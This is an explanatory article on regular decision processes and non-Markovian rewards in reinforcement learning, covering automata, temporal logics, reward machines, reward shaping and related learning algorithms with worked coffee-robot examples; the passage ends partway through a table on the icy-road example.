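# Regular decision processes: reinforcement learning when rewards and transitions depend on the past, and what temporal logic can guarantee

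## What does the Markov assumption exclude, and how can dependence on the past be written down?

A regular decision process (RDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step decision making in which the next observation and the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The dependence must be one that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can track. Ronen Brafman and Giuseppe De Giacomo introduced the model in 2019. It is used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards how to act, and it describes the past with methods from formal language theory and temporal logic. An RDP relaxes one assumption of the Markov decision process, the simpler model used in most reinforcement learning work.

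### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T and a reward function R. At each step the agent, which may be a program or a robot, sees the current state s and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a number, the reward R(s, a, s′). A policy is a rule for picking actions. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return adds up the rewards of the whole run but gives later ones less weight:

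r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives it two roles. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the sum stays finite even if the run never ends. Discounting also favours reaching rewards sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84.

The Markov assumption is the condition that T and R depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. It shrinks the problem a great deal. An MDP with an infinite horizon always has an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring how it got there. The assumption also ties the values of neighbouring states together. Let V(s) be the highest expected return obtainable from state s. The Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician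 Richard Bellman, is then

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · ( R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) )

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over all possible next states, for the action that makes this average largest. For example, an agent in a corridor gets a reward of 1 for stepping through the door at the end, with γ = 0.9. The cell next to the door has value 1, the cell before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The best action in every cell is to walk towards the door, where the values are higher.

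An agent that knows T and R can plan, that is, compute V without acting in the environment. The standard method is dynamic programming, which works backward from the values of later states to those of earlier ones. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, give a running time of order K⁴ when the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most K, because the computation goes through the possible next states once for each step, state and action.

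An agent that doesn't know T and R has to learn by trial. Some methods estimate the two functions from experience and then plan with the estimates. Q-learning instead works without a model, keeping an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves that estimate towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the state just reached. With either approach, the agent must sometimes try actions that look inferior, because it has no other way to find out whether they are.

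Learners are usually expected to come with a PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct", which goes back to Leslie Valiant in 1984). For any error ε and failure probability δ that the user chooses, the algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) requires the algorithm to do this in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, ln(1/δ) and parameters that describe the environment.

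The number of samples needed depends heavily on what is in that list. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a classical lower bound. With no limit on the number of states or on the set of candidate policies, the number of samples needed can grow like the number of actions raised to the power of the number of steps. For two actions and 30 steps, that is more than a billion.

### What the assumption leaves out

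*Regular Decision Processes* (Brafman and De Giacomo, 2019) opens with everyday examples. A person is more likely to get into a restricted area after obtaining permission. A car is more likely to skid if it has rained and the sun has not shone since, and even more likely if frost followed the rain. A robot should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if its owner asked for some. The permission and skidding examples have non-Markovian dynamics because past events affect what happens next, while the coffee example has a non-Markovian reward because the request changes only what the delivery is worth.

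They give probabilities for the driving example. An undamaged car stands at A and the driver sets off for B. If it has rained, then frozen, and stayed very cold since, the car arrives damaged with probability 0.1, fails to arrive (and takes damage) with probability 0.1, and arrives safely with probability 0.8. If it has only rained and not become warm since, each of the two bad outcomes has probability 0.01. On a day at 1 °C, a state that records only the car's position, its condition and today's temperature can be the same in both cases. The action is also the same, but the bad outcomes are ten times as likely in the first case, so no transition function T(s′ | s, a) over such states can give the correct probabilities for both.

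An observation is what the agent sees at one step, and the history, or trace, is the sequence of actions and observations so far. In an MDP the latest observation is the state, and it is enough to predict the next observation and reward for any action. Papers on RDPs often call the observation "the state" too, although in an RDP the prediction also requires earlier history.

The choice of state therefore determines what the Markov assumption excludes. Murphy remarks that the assumption loses no generality in principle, since one can always enlarge the state until it contains the entire past. In practice this works poorly, because such a state never occurs twice in one run, which gives the agent little chance to learn from repetition, and the number of such states grows exponentially with the length of the run.

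### The usual remedies

A designer can add memory variables by hand. One yes/no variable, "permission obtained", makes the restricted-area example Markovian. Brafman and De Giacomo object to this as a general solution for two reasons. First, designers often build a robot's state representation around its sensors, and may know little about the place where the robot will work, including which past events matter there. Second, even a designer who can change the state may find it much simpler to describe the dependence on the past directly, because the equivalent Markovian model can be exponentially larger. Each added yes/no variable doubles the number of states, so twenty multiply it by about a million.

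Another remedy is to treat the last k states as the state, which gives a k-order MDP. When the observations are images, practitioners call this frame stacking. With 100 possible observations and k = 5, there are ten billion possible windows. No choice of k handles the permission example, because the permit stays valid indefinitely, but one obtained k + 1 steps ago has dropped out of the window, so its holder can't be distinguished from someone without a permit. Windows do work when the influence of the past fades. Dobson and colleagues describe the relevant condition, filter stability, under which two different initial guesses about the situation soon agree if both are updated on the same events. If the guesses converge fast enough, a short recent history is nearly as good as the whole history.

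The most general of the common remedies is the partially observable MDP (POMDP). The environment still has a Markovian state, but the agent cannot see it and receives only observations whose probabilities depend on it. In a standard example, the agent must decide when to feed a baby whose hunger is hidden, but it can observe fussiness and the time since the last feed. The agent maintains a belief, a probability for each hidden state, and updates it at every step by Bayes' rule. It first adjusts the belief for how its action may have changed the state. Then it multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the state would produce the new observation, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a hungry baby is fussy 80% of the time and a fed one 20%. Starting from even odds, one fussy spell raises the probability of hunger to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94 if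 nothing has changed in between.

The belief contains everything in the history that bears on the best next action, so a POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. There are infinitely many beliefs. One can approximate them with a grid, but Dobson and colleagues point out that a sufficiently fine grid has exponentially many points, just as the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. Exact planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that planning over an infinite horizon is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

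These are worst cases, and extra structure helps. Dobson and colleagues prove that near-optimal planning takes quasipolynomial time (more than any polynomial, far less than an exponential) if some decoder can correctly guess the hidden state from a single observation with at least a fixed probability, whatever that state is. Their planner still needs the full model, including the hidden states. This relates to Brafman and De Giacomo's other complaint about POMDPs, that somebody has to postulate the unobservable part of the world before learning from observations can start.

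RDPs lie between MDPs and POMDPs. *Regular decision processes* (Brafman and De Giacomo, 2024) characterises them as POMDPs whose hidden state is a regular function of the entire history. "Regular" is a term from formal language theory.

### Regular expressions and finite automata

A regular expression describes a set of sequences. `a; b` stands for a followed by b, `a + b` for either one, and `a*` for any number of repetitions of a, including none. Take a log in which every step is a permission, an entry or some other event. The rule "permission before entry" admits exactly the logs that match

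`other* + (other*; permission; any*)`

where `any` matches each of the three events. Either the log contains nothing but other events, or a permission comes before any entry and after that anything may follow.

Every regular expression has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA has a finite set of states, one of them the start state, and a transition function that fixes the next state from the present state and the event just read. Some of its states are accepting, and the DFA accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting state when the sequence ends. For the permission rule three states are enough:

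| Automaton state | On permission | On entry | On any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permit yet (start; accepting) | Permit held | Rule broken | No permit yet |
| Permit held (accepting) | Permit held | Permit held | Permit held |
| Rule broken (not accepting) | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken |

The log "other, permission, other, other, entry" ends in "Permit held", and the DFA accepts it. The log "other, entry, permission" ends in "Rule broken", because a permit granted after entry does not undo the violation. The table's three rows are enough for a log of any length, whereas a window of the last k steps is not.

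An automaton state is a summary of the history, which the agent computes rather than observes in the environment. It can be used to check a rule or as memory in a model. For example, to predict whether a guard will open the door, an observer needs to know only whether somebody has ever issued a permit. The probabilities in an RDP depend on summaries of this kind.

A DFA cannot express every kind of dependence on the past. Brafman and De Giacomo give the example of a robot that earns its reward if the number of cups it has served equals the number of requests. Suppose a DFA with N states could check this. There are N + 1 logs consisting only of 0 to N requests, so two of them, with i and j requests, must end in the same state. If we append i servings to each, the DFA accepts both or rejects both, but the counts match only in the first. A DFA could check the condition if the number of unanswered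 requests were capped, since a finite set of states can count up to a fixed limit.

### Temporal logic

Negating a rule or requiring two rules at once is awkward with regular expressions, whereas temporal logics have "not" and "and" as basic connectives. To negate a regular expression, a designer has to build the corresponding DFA, which can be exponentially larger than the expression, swap its accepting and non-accepting states, and translate the result back into a regular expression.

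The formulas of a temporal logic are built from basic facts such as "at the door" or "raining", whereas an environment supplies coordinates or camera images. A labelling function connects the two by mapping each situation to the set of basic facts that hold in it. It is written L: S → 2ᴾ, where S is the set of situations, P is the set of basic facts and 2ᴾ is the set of all subsets of P. In the grid-world experiments in *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (Lenaers and van Otterlo, 2021), the facts record the agent's column and row. Brafman and De Giacomo also include a fact for the action just taken, so that formulas can refer to it. The truth of a formula depends only on the labels, so a correct formula gives the wrong result if a sensor labels an icy road as dry.

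Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying concurrent programs, describes infinite sequences. It adds four temporal operators to "not" (`¬`), "and" (`∧`), "or" (`∨`) and "if … then" (`→`). `X p` means that p holds at the next step, `F p` that p holds now or at some later step, and `G p` that p holds now and at every later step. `p U q`, read "p until q", means that q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it. The permission rule becomes `(¬entry U permission) ∨ G ¬entry`, which means that nobody enters until there is permission, or nobody ever enters. The second half is necessary because "until" requires that permission eventually arrives.

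Many tasks end, however, and for these the variant LTLf interprets the same formulas over finite sequences. This changes what some formulas mean. Over an infinite run, `G F charged` requires the battery to be full infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi observe in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that over a finite run it requires only that the battery be full at the last step, because no later step remains. LTLf is less expressive than DFAs and cannot express, for example, that a trace has even length, which a DFA can check with two states.

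De Giacomo and Vardi closed this gap in 2013 with LDLf, linear dynamic logic over finite traces, which places regular expressions inside formulas and can express exactly what regular expressions can. Its characteristic form is `⟨ρ⟩φ`: some stretch of the trace that starts here matches the expression ρ, and φ holds at the point where that stretch stops. With `true` for a step of any kind and `end` for the end of the trace, here are three rules and how to read them aloud, the first in LTLf and the others in LDLf:

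- `G (order → F served)`: "Whenever a guest orders, the guest gets served, then or later."
- `⟨true*; rain; temp<0; (¬(temp>2))*⟩end`: "At some point it rained, at the next step the temperature was below zero, and it has not risen above two degrees since."
- `⟨true*; request; (¬delivery)*; delivery⟩end`: "Ann asked for coffee, had received none since, and has just received it."

The rain formula is the condition for the icy drive. Brafman and De Giacomo attach a reward of 10 to the coffee formula. A second cup earns nothing unless Ann makes a new request after the first cup comes. This holds even if she made two requests before the first cup, because the formula does not count requests.

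A rule that something must never happen is a safety property. `G ¬collision` is one, and so is the permission rule. A violation occurs at a definite step, and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property requires that something happen eventually, as in `F delivered`. No finite part of an infinite run can refute it, since the delivery may still come. De Giacomo and Vardi therefore caution that "liveness" is not quite apt for finite traces, where it is settled by the last step whether the property holds.

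The difference is visible in the automata. The DFA for `G ¬collision` starts in an accepting state and leaves it permanently at the first collision. The DFA for `F delivered` starts in a non-accepting state and moves permanently to an accepting one at the first delivery. (Infinite runs have no last state, so automata over them need a different acceptance rule.) The DFA for the restaurant rule leaves its accepting state whenever an order is open and returns when the guest is served, so whether it accepts a finite trace depends on when the trace stops.

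## What changes when only the reward depends on the past?

The coffee robot is easier to handle than the icy road because its transitions are Markovian and only its reward depends on the past. A non-Markovian reward decision process (NMRDP) models such cases. It has the states, actions and transition function of an MDP, but its reward function R maps the whole history so far to a number.

### Rewards attached to temporal formulas

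Nobody can write out R as a table, because there are infinitely many histories. In 1996 Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, proposed describing it with a finite list of temporal formulas φ₁, …, φₘ, each with a number rᵢ attached. The reward at each step is then

R(history) = the sum of rᵢ over all formulas φᵢ that the history satisfies

The agent receives a formula's reward at every step where the formula is true of the history so far. Designers can usually find states that make the effects of a robot's actions Markovian. Rewards are harder to make Markovian, because people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time, such as responding to a request.

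Since a reward should depend on what has already happened, they wrote the formulas in a past-tense version of LTL. With letters for the operators, `O p` means that p held at least once, now or earlier, `Y p` that p held at the previous step, and `p S q` ("p since q") that q held at some point and p has held at every step after it. Small differences between formulas can matter a lot:

- `delivery ∧ O request` pays for every cup after the first request, so one request in the morning makes all the day's coffee profitable.
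- `delivery ∧ Y(¬delivery S request)` pays only for the first cup after a request.

Because the rewards add up, a designer can also give larger rewards for faster deliveries. Suppose three formulas give rewards of 5, 3 and 2 for a delivery within one, two and three steps of the request, respectively. A delivery after one step satisfies all three formulas and earns 10. A delivery after two steps earns 5, and one after three steps earns 2.

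Dynamic programming cannot solve an NMRDP directly, because the same state can have different values after different histories. Bacchus and colleagues therefore gave an algorithm that turns the NMRDP into an equivalent MDP by attaching to each state a formula that records the relevant part of the past. An optimal policy for the new MDP is also optimal for the original process.

Later work largely aimed to keep the new MDP small. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) gives an example with two states, in which the agent earns a reward only the first time it reaches the second one. The equivalent MDP has four states because it needs one extra bit to record whether the agent has been there before. In larger problems, the 1996 translation does more computation in advance to keep the MDP small, while a cruder one from 1997 is faster but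 produces a larger MDP. Thiébaux and colleagues wanted to use search algorithms that explore only part of the state space before a deadline, so their translation runs during the search and creates only the states that the search reaches. To do this, they switched to a future-tense logic with a symbol, `$`, that marks when the agent receives a reward.

Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, kept the additive rule and replaced the special-purpose logics with LTLf and LDLf. LDLf can express all the past-tense formulas from 1996 and all the examples from 2006. They compile each formula into a DFA and run the DFAs alongside the environment. If each DFA is as small as possible, their combination is too, as long as the model tracks which formula each reward comes from. Adding a reward later requires only one more DFA.

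Even the smallest possible construction can be large. In the worst case, the DFA's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although Brafman and colleagues say that it is manageable in most cases. The sizes of the automata also multiply, so ten formulas with three-state DFAs can give each environment state 59,049 copies.

### The coffee robot, worked in full

For example, a robot carries a jug of coffee along a corridor with three cells: an order counter on the left, a hall in the middle and the guests' table on the right. It starts in the hall, where it can go left or right, and from either end it can only return to the hall. An order is always waiting at the counter, so the label `request` holds whenever the robot arrives there. The label `delivery` holds whenever it arrives at the table. The first cup delivered after a request earns a reward of 10.

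The formula is the one from the previous section, `⟨true*; request; (¬delivery)*; delivery⟩end`. Its DFA needs three states:

| Automaton state | On request | On delivery | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open order (start) | Order open | No open order | No open order |
| Order open | Order open | Just served | Order open |
| Just served (accepting) | Order open | No open order | No open order |

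Here is a run of seven moves:

| Move | Robot arrives at | Label | Automaton state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Table | delivery | No open order | 0 |
| 2 | Hall | – | No open order | 0 |
| 3 | Counter | request | Order open | 0 |
| 4 | Hall | – | Order open | 0 |
| 5 | Table | delivery | Just served | 10 |
| 6 | Hall | – | No open order | 0 |
| 7 | Table | delivery | No open order | 0 |

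Moves 1, 5 and 7 are the same step from the hall to the table, but their rewards are 0, 10 and 0. No reward function over positions alone can produce these different rewards.

The remedy is to make the state a pair consisting of the robot's cell and the automaton state, which gives the product MDP. When the robot moves from cell s to cell s′, the automaton moves from q to the state that the table above gives for the label of s′. The probabilities are still those of the corridor, because the automaton adds no randomness. The step to the table now always earns 10 from (hall, order open) and always 0 from (hall, no open order), so the reward is Markovian. The robot can reach only five of the nine pairs. For example, it can never be at the counter without an open order.

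The robot also needs the extra state to act well. A fixed policy that looks only at the robot's cell must always turn the same way in the hall. If it always turns right, the robot never takes an order, and if it always turns left, the robot never serves one, so it earns nothing either way. The optimal policy for the product MDP turns left when no order is open and right when one is, and earns 10 every four steps. With γ = 0.9, the value of being in the hall with an open order satisfies V = 10 + 0.9⁴V, which gives V ≈ 29.08. The value of being in the hall without an order is 0.9² times that, about 23.55, because the robot first needs two moves to fetch one.

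### Reward machines

A DFA only accepts or rejects, so the designer has to attach the rewards separately, whereas a reward machine outputs them itself. In its simple form, a reward machine has a finite set of states, a start state, and two functions of the current state and label, one giving the next state and the other giving the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018, and their *Reward Machines* (2020) also defines a general form, in which each machine state outputs a whole reward function over the environment's states and actions.

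The coffee task needs only two machine states:

| Machine state | On request | On delivery | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open order | Order open, reward 0 | No open order, reward 0 | No open order, reward 0 |
| Order open | Order open, reward 0 | No open order, reward 10 | Order open, reward 0 |

The DFA's third state served only to mark when the reward is given, which the reward machine marks on the transition. A machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. Machines with more states can express any reward that depends only on which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches.

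People program the rewards, but in most reinforcement learning the agent can't see the program and has to discover by trial what its designer already knows. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the agent the program, in the form of a reward machine, so that it can learn more from each step.

Their main method is counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). Suppose the robot walks from the hall to the table with no open order and earns 0. Ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP updates one entry, the value of going right in (hall, no open order). But the reward machine also specifies that the same walk with an open order would have earned 10 and led to the state "no open order". CRM gives the learner both experiences, so the robot learns what to do with an order before it has ever taken one. In general, one real step gives one update for every machine state.

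With tabular Q-learning, CRM still converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every product state infinitely often. The proof depends on the environment being Markovian. The robot would have reached the table with the same probability in any machine state, so the imagined experience has the right distribution. In an RDP, the automaton state can also change the transitions, so this argument fails.

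In the experiments, CRM beat plain learning on the product MDP in nearly every task. In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, had to run back and forth between two points. With CRM, it completed an average of nine laps per episode by the end of training. The same algorithm without CRM was no better than random after 30 million steps. With a hierarchical method that learned a separate policy for each machine transition, the robot completed about six laps, because it ran at full speed to each turning point and overshot. With CRM, it learned to brake because the training took the next leg into account.

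CRM helps less when the agent is unlikely to reach one stage's goal by chance while pursuing another's. In a second HalfCheetah task, where the only large reward lay at the end of a chain of five checkpoints, the hierarchical method reached the end in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and took 120 in some runs. CRM also needs more computation per step because it makes one update per machine state.

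### Reward shaping

The coffee robot gets no reward until it finishes an errand, which makes learning slow at first. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards, but careless shaping can change which policy is optimal. Suppose the designer gives a bonus of 12 for every arrival at the counter. With γ = 0.9 and the robot starting in the hall, shuttling between the counter and the hall has a value of about 63, while taking orders to the table has a value of about 58. The optimal policy is therefore to keep shuttling and never deliver an order.

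Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, avoids this. The designer chooses a number Φ(s), the potential, for every state s. Each step from s to s′ then earns an additional

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the coffee robot, the potential can depend on the machine state alone and measure the distance to the next payment. Two machine transitions are still missing when no order is open, so Φ = −2, and one is missing when an order is open, so Φ = −1. With γ = 0.9 the shaped rewards are:

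| Change of machine state | Original reward | F | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open order → no open order | 0 | 0.9·(−2) + 2 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No open order → order open | 0 | 0.9·(−1) + 2 = 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Order open → order open | 0 | 0.9·(−1) + 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Order open → no open order | 10 | 0.9·(−2) + 1 = −0.8 | 9.2 |

The robot now gets a reward of 1.1 as soon as it takes an order, and loses a little of it when it serves the order and has to start again.

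The optimal policy stays the same because the added rewards cancel. Over a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … they add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so only −Φ(s₀) is left, and no policy can influence that. All policies therefore gain the same amount, and their ranking cannot change. Starting from the hall without an order, the gain is exactly 2. The value of the best policy rises from 23.55 to 25.55. The policy of always turning right used to earn nothing and now collects 0.2 at every step, for a discounted total of 2.

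When a run ends, no later term cancels the last potential, so the usual solution is to set the potential of every final state to zero. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that, oddly, this can give a robot a large immediate reward for failing. In their example, an office robot must bring coffee once, for a reward of 1, and the run ends without reward if it breaks a decoration. Their method computes the potentials automatically by treating the machine as a small MDP and taking the negative of each state's value. At γ = 0.9, this gives −0.9 before the robot has coffee and −1 afterwards. Waiting then earns 0.09 or 0.1 per step, but breaking a decoration earns 0.9 or 1.0 at once. The theorem still holds, because 0.09 per step forever also adds up to 0.9, so breaking things is worth no more than standing still. Early in training, however, the robot may still favour breaking decorations because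 the reward is large and immediate.

The theorem is about which policy is optimal and doesn't cover how fast an agent finds it. In the experiments, shaping sped up Q-learning and CRM in grid worlds, but it didn't help in continuous environments, and it made the hierarchical method worse.

### Learning the environment only once

CRM works without a model of the environment. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) uses the same independence for agents that build one. Its algorithm, QR-Max, extends an older one called R-Max, which counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Until the count reaches a threshold m, R-Max treats the action as if it led to the highest possible return, so the agent plans its way to places it hasn't explored.

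On a product MDP, R-Max repeats this for every automaton state, as if the corridor might change its layout when somebody orders coffee. QR-Max uses the fact that the probabilities factorise:

P(s′, q′ | s, q, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(q′ | s′, q)

QR-Max learns the environment's transitions once for each state and action, and the automaton's transitions once for each automaton state and next environment state. If the automaton is deterministic, one observation is enough to learn each of its transitions. With 100 cells, 4 actions, 10 automaton states and a threshold of 39 observations, the value used in the experiments, R-Max may need 100 · 10 · 4 · 39 = 156,000 observations before everything is known. QR-Max needs at most 100 · 4 · 39 + 100 · 10 = 16,600. It also has a PAC guarantee, meaning that with high probability, the number of steps on which its policy is not near-optimal is at most polynomial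 in the size of the problem and the required accuracy.

Trapasso and colleagues counted the training steps until the learned policy was statistically indistinguishable from an optimal one, and averaged the counts over ten runs. QR-MaxRM, a variant, and QRM, the original Q-learning method for reward machines, are both given the reward machine in advance. QRM is equivalent to CRM in small discrete environments.

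| Environment | QR-Max | QR-MaxRM | R-Max | QRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid | 14,483 | 4,150 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| 12 × 9 office with walls and ornaments | 24,222 | 3,125 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| 15 × 15 maze with two coffee machines | 20,150 | 5,630 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

QR-Max needs between a third and an eleventh as much experience as R-Max, and knowing the reward machine in advance reduces the amount much further. QRM does poorly in the maze for a different reason. It spent millions of steps settled on the nearer coffee machine, where coffee earns a reward of 1, although coffee from the farther one earns 1,000.

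### Preferences instead of numbers

All these methods need numerical rewards, and even with a correct automaton the numbers take some care to choose. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use the automaton only to rank runs. One of their scoring rules is

score = w₁ · (subgoals completed in the right order) − w₂ · (distance to the next subgoal)

with w₁ much larger than w₂. A coffee robot that has taken an order and stands in the hall scores higher than one that went straight to the table. The score itself never becomes a reward. From pairs of runs, the method trains a reward function whose total is higher for the preferred run by at least a fixed margin, and an ordinary algorithm then learns a policy from that function. This resembles learning from human feedback, with an automaton in place of the human judges.

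In two of four grid worlds, the version that keeps updating its reward function during training earned the most reward per training step. In the other two, the preference-based methods were competitive with hand-written rewards and reward machines. A second scoring rule adds up the values that an agent learned for automaton transitions in a simpler environment. On 200 runs of a game with a key, a chest and a dragon, these scores correlated at 0.92 with the number of completed subgoals and at 0.87 with total reward. Alinejad and colleagues also let a policy continue from the points where partial runs had stopped. The policy finished the task 94% of the time after high-scoring runs and 73% after low-scoring ones.

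They prove that the learned policy is near-optimal if the learned return is close to the true return on most runs, but rankings alone cannot ensure that it is. Suppose the automaton ranks serving a guest above doing nothing, and doing nothing above spilling coffee on someone. Whether a shortcut with a 5% risk of spilling is worth taking depends on how much worse the spill is, which the ranking doesn't specify. The method removes the need to choose reward values when the order of outcomes is enough to determine good behaviour, as in the subgoal sequences of these experiments.

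### Rewards that need counting

Like a DFA, a reward machine cannot check whether a robot has served exactly as many cups as guests requested. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack, a memory of unlimited size in which the machine can read and remove only the topmost symbol. For the cups, the machine puts a token on the stack at each request and takes one off at each serving. An empty stack then means that no request is open. (A second kind of token can record surplus servings.)

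A stack also preserves the order of what it stores. In one task, an agent has to find treasure in a maze and go back by exactly the same path. The machine pushes every move onto the stack on the way in, so on the way out the top symbol is always the next move to reverse.

The product MDP can become very large because its states now include the contents of the stack. For a path of 20 moves in four directions, there are about 1.1 trillion possible stacks. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also define policies that use only the top k symbols. In the maze, a policy with k = 1 can still be optimal because the best next move depends only on the top symbol. Agents given the full stack and agents given only the top symbol both learned a 5 × 5 maze, but only the latter also learned the 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 mazes.

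Other tasks may require looking at more symbols from the top of the stack. One can test whether k symbols are enough by solving the full problem and checking that states with the same top k symbols have the same value and the same best actions. This test requires limiting the stack's height and solving the large problem that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) instead adds counters to a reward machine. With two or more counters, the machine can compute anything a computer can, so it is more expressive than one with a stack. In the maze, however, it must encode the path as one enormous number, and agents using it learned at most the 5 × 5 maze. In a task that only required repeating one event as often as another, a counter agent with counterfactual updates did about as well as the best stack agent.

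### When the reward machine is unknown

So far the designer has supplied the machine, but an agent that sees only labels and rewards has to infer it from its own traces. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) tested four combinations, each pairing Q-learning or R-Max with an algorithm that learns automata. A common approach is to look for the smallest machine that reproduces all recorded rewards, learn a policy with it, and revise the machine when a new trace contradicts it.

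Suppose the coffee robot has recorded three traces (leaving out steps without a label):

- delivery: reward 0
- request, delivery: rewards 0, 10
- request, delivery, delivery: rewards 0, 10, 0

A one-state machine cannot fit these, because it would have to give both 0 and 10 for the same label. The two-state machine above fits all three, and so does a larger machine that tracks up to two open orders and gives a reward for each. The two machines differ only after two requests in a row, when the second cup earns 0 from the two-state machine and 10 from the larger one.

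*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that several machines can encode the same reward function and differ only on label sequences that the environment never produces. These differences are harmless, but differences on sequences that are possible and that the agent's current policy avoids are more serious. A robot that has settled on the two-state machine has no reason to collect two orders before serving, so it might never discover that the second order earns a reward too. It has to keep exploring even when its machine fits everything it has seen.

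Wrong labels make this inference harder. Suppose the sensor at the counter misses 5% of requests. Some traces then show a delivery that earns 10 without a recorded request, while others show the same labels and a reward of 0. No deterministic machine can produce both, so a search for an exact fit fails. If the traces are long enough that they all differ, an exact fit may exist, but it needs extra states to reproduce the sensor's mistakes. The learner therefore has to tolerate some errors and decide which contradictions are noise and which are evidence of a missing state.

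Wrong labels also cause trouble when the machine is known, because the agent loses track of the automaton state. How much harm this does depends on the automaton. If the coffee robot misses a request at the counter, it turns back in the hall and hears the order on its next visit, so it loses two moves. The automaton for "permission before entry" has no transition back from "permit held", so if a sensor falsely reports a permission in 1% of steps, the chance that the agent wrongly believes it has a permit reaches 63% after 100 steps. QR-Max and its guarantee assume that the agent always observes the true automaton state. Trapasso and colleagues note that the problem otherwise becomes partially observable, and the agent would have to maintain a belief over automaton states, as in a POMDP.

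## What is a regular decision process?

A reward machine can describe the coffee robot but not the icy road, where the past also changes what an action does. RDPs can describe both. They are a restricted version of the non-Markovian decision process (NMDP).

### Decision processes with unrestricted memory

An NMDP has a set of observations S, a set of actions A, a starting observation and two functions that depend on the history h. The transition function tr(h, a, s′) gives the probability that the next observation is s′ if the agent takes action a after h. The reward function r(h) gives the reward for h.

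Without further restrictions, this model is too general to use. For example, suppose a box has a button and a lamp, and the lamp lights up on the nth press if the nth digit of some infinite sequence of 0s and 1s is a 1. Each such sequence defines a different NMDP. There are uncountably many sequences but only countably many finite descriptions, so most of these NMDPs can't be written down. Nobody can learn one from experience either, because a thousand presses reveal only a thousand digits, which don't determine the next one.

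Wang and Li (2025), in *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator*, prove in the language of category theory that taking the whole history as the state turns every NMDP into an equivalent MDP. For the box, however, the new MDP has infinitely many states and is no easier to write down or learn than the original.

### Rules with temporal formulas

The 2019 definition in *Regular Decision Processes* admits only those NMDPs that a finite set of rules can describe. A transition rule has four parts, written (φ, a, P′, π):

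- φ is an LDLf formula that the history must satisfy for the rule to apply.
- a is the action that the rule describes.
- P′ is the set of basic facts that the action can change.
- π is a probability distribution over the new values of those facts.

If the agent takes action a after a history that satisfies φ, the facts in P′ get new values according to π, and all other facts stay as they were. An observation is a list of the facts that are true.

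The formulas for the same action must be mutually exclusive, because otherwise two rules with different probabilities could apply at once. In the 2019 definition, the formulas need not cover every history, and an action is unavailable if none of its rules applies. Abadi and Brafman, in *Learning and Solving Regular Decision Processes*, also require the formulas to cover every history, so that every action always has some effect.

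Each reward rule is a pair (φ, r) of a formula and an amount, and works as it does in an NMRDP, so the coffee robot's rule stays the same.

The 2024 journal version of *Regular Decision Processes* calls a process in this rule form a "factored RDP" and allows regular expressions as well as temporal formulas.

### The icy road

The driving example needs two formulas about the weather so far:

- `wet` = `⟨true*; rain; (¬(temp>5))*⟩end`: "It rained at some point, and the temperature has not been above 5 °C since."
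- `icy` = `⟨true*; rain; temp<0; (¬(temp>2))*⟩end`, the rain formula from the first section.

Other facts record whether the car is at A, whether it is at B and whether it is damaged. Brafman and De Giacomo give two rules for the action `drive`, and in both of them P′ consists of these three facts:

| History | At B, undamaged | At B, damaged | At neither place, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
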